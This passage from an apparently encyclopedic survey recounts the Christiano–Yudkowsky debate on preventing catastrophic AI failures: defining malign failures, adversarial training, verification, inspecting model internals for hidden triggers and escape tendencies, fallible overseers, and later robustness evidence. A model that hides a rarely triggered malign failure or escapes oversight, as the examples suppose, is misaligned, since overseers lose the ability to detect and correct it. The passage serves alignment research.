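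Christiano's definition focuses on what he calls *malign* failures, in which a model uses its intelligence against people. The easy property he has in mind is that the model never chooses an action designed to break its training process, though it can still make many ordinary mistakes. He hopes the boundary between malign failures and ordinary mistakes will be clearer for models that help people correct them, but describes this as highly speculative.

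Yudkowsky argues that a willingness to accept correction may have a fairly short description but is hard to achieve, because it conflicts with the way capable minds tend to reason. His analogy is a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, keeps this belief however much it learns, and is otherwise fully rational. Such a mind may be possible, but he doubts that anyone could produce it by training on examples of how people would behave if 51 were prime.

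This part of the disagreement is more about minds than learning theory. If Yudkowsky is right, ensuring even this one property on every input may be as hard as matching a complicated target.

### Knowing that the search was complete

Even with a clear definition of catastrophe, a developer needs a reason to believe that no input will cause the model to produce one. In an early 2018 essay, Christiano called this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that AI systems built with existing methods might be impossible to align. He discussed adversarial training, formal verification and methods for examining a model's internal computations. His hopes for all three depend on an overseer that is more capable than the model being trained and can recognise a malign failure from the model's input and output.

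Adversarial training can miss failures no matter how long the search lasts. Christiano imagines a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

A proof would cover every input, but it needs a specification. Christiano suggests using a reliable model of the overseer, which could be slow because developers would need it only for the proof. He also suggests giving the adversary more options than real inputs provide. If this stronger adversary can't make the model fail, no real input can. The range calculations in verification programs work the same way, because they include combinations of internal values that no input could produce.

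He is more optimistic about examining internal computations for malign failures than for ordinary mistakes. Gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the model that are also active during training, where an overseer can examine them. The condition that triggers the failure may still be as rare as the string s.

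Christiano imagines aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. Tests would show only that the people always solve them. By looking inside their heads, the aliens might discover that the people would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. But he warns that if overseers keep training away the failures they understand, the only failures left may be ones they don't understand.

A reader of the essay thought that an adversary with enough information could plausibly find every failure, but that it would be very hard for developers to know it had found them all. He also expected a worst-case guarantee to take far more queries to the model than training does. Christiano replied that this may not be true of an easy property. If even a random model has the property, or every model has a close neighbour that does, checking for it may add little to the work of training.

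The overseer is also a learned model, with its own rare errors. Another participant pointed out that it might detect malign behaviour in almost every model except the one it was currently checking. Christiano proposed making checks of the current model about half of the overseer's work. If the overseer's average error across all its work is ε, its average error on those checks is then at most 2ε, as in the density-ratio bound with C = 2. But an overseer with a low error rate over many checks could still miss the one input that matters. Christiano accepted that his plan needs an argument that the overseer's task isn't too hard.

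The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, hopes to avoid this search by estimating the risk from a model's weights.

### Small errors in large projects

One participant in the 2018 discussion objected that avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from doing a task well if the task is important enough. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, would take many decisions, and a series of small mistakes could add up to a disaster.

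Whether occasional mistakes make a project fail depends on how the mistakes are related. Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions and fails if more than 50 of them are wrong. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the project fails less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. If instead one underlying error makes all 1,000 decisions wrong in 1% of projects and none wrong in the rest, the average error rate is still 1%, but 1% of projects fail. The second case is more realistic for a single model, and voting among its answers wouldn't help.

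The same participant wrote Christiano's approach as a formula. Let g(x, h(x)) measure how good a model's output is at input x, and let c(x, h(x)) measure how catastrophic it is. Training then tries to maximise

E_{x∼D} [ g(x, h(x)) ] − max_x c(x, h(x))

The value of an output often depends on other outputs, so outputs can't always be judged separately. A single wrong character can make a whole program crash. Several copies of a system that need to meet must all choose the same place, and no single choice is right or wrong by itself.

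Christiano replied that an overseer can judge each decision by the difference it makes, given everything else the system is likely to do. He also said any decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so they count against his plan only if some rival system would handle them better. In his view, the catastrophe term is meant only to stop any one decision from mattering vastly more than the rest, and he conceded that it can't always do this.

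This reply addresses competition better than safety. If all systems make correlated mistakes, a safe system may not fall behind its rivals, but its projects can still fail irreversibly.

### Later assessments

In 2024, the essayist Zack Davis compared the two positions with newer evidence in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He describes how Madry and colleagues used adversarial training on a handwritten-digit classifier. Attackers then had to make larger changes to an image to fool the classifier, and these often changed which digit a person would see too. For example, they deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4.

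Some altered pictures had changed people's judgements as well as a classifier's, and Davis took this as another sign that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove the squiggles. He called his own view inexpert and said it might still be too early to decide who was right. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a model that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs isn't safe as a guide for an enormous search.

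Some readers were less optimistic. One argued that adversarial training makes a network rely less on particular features but doesn't fix the underlying difference from human vision. Another replied that larger vision models become more like people, who recognise objects mainly by shape. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape about 96% of the time, and one very large model did so 87% of the time. It was unclear from the discussion how much of this improvement came from size and how much from changes in training.

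Readers also disagreed about whether the categories that matter have learnable boundaries. One argued that a tiny change to a business plan can completely change its outcome, so no classifier of profitable plans could be robust to small changes. The reply was that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that the danger is that a model accurate on ordinary plans will be wrong about artificial ones.

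Later measurements support part of Christiano's prediction. Adversarially trained image classifiers improve with size and data, though the trend suggests that matching people would take an impractical amount of computation. These measurements don't settle the dispute about powerful AI, because attackers in the experiments could change each pixel only slightly, and the correct label was assumed to stay the same. As one of Davis's critics pointed out, a system searching for ways to change the world has no such limit. Someone would have to label the strange situations it finds, and people may also be fooled by adversarial examples.
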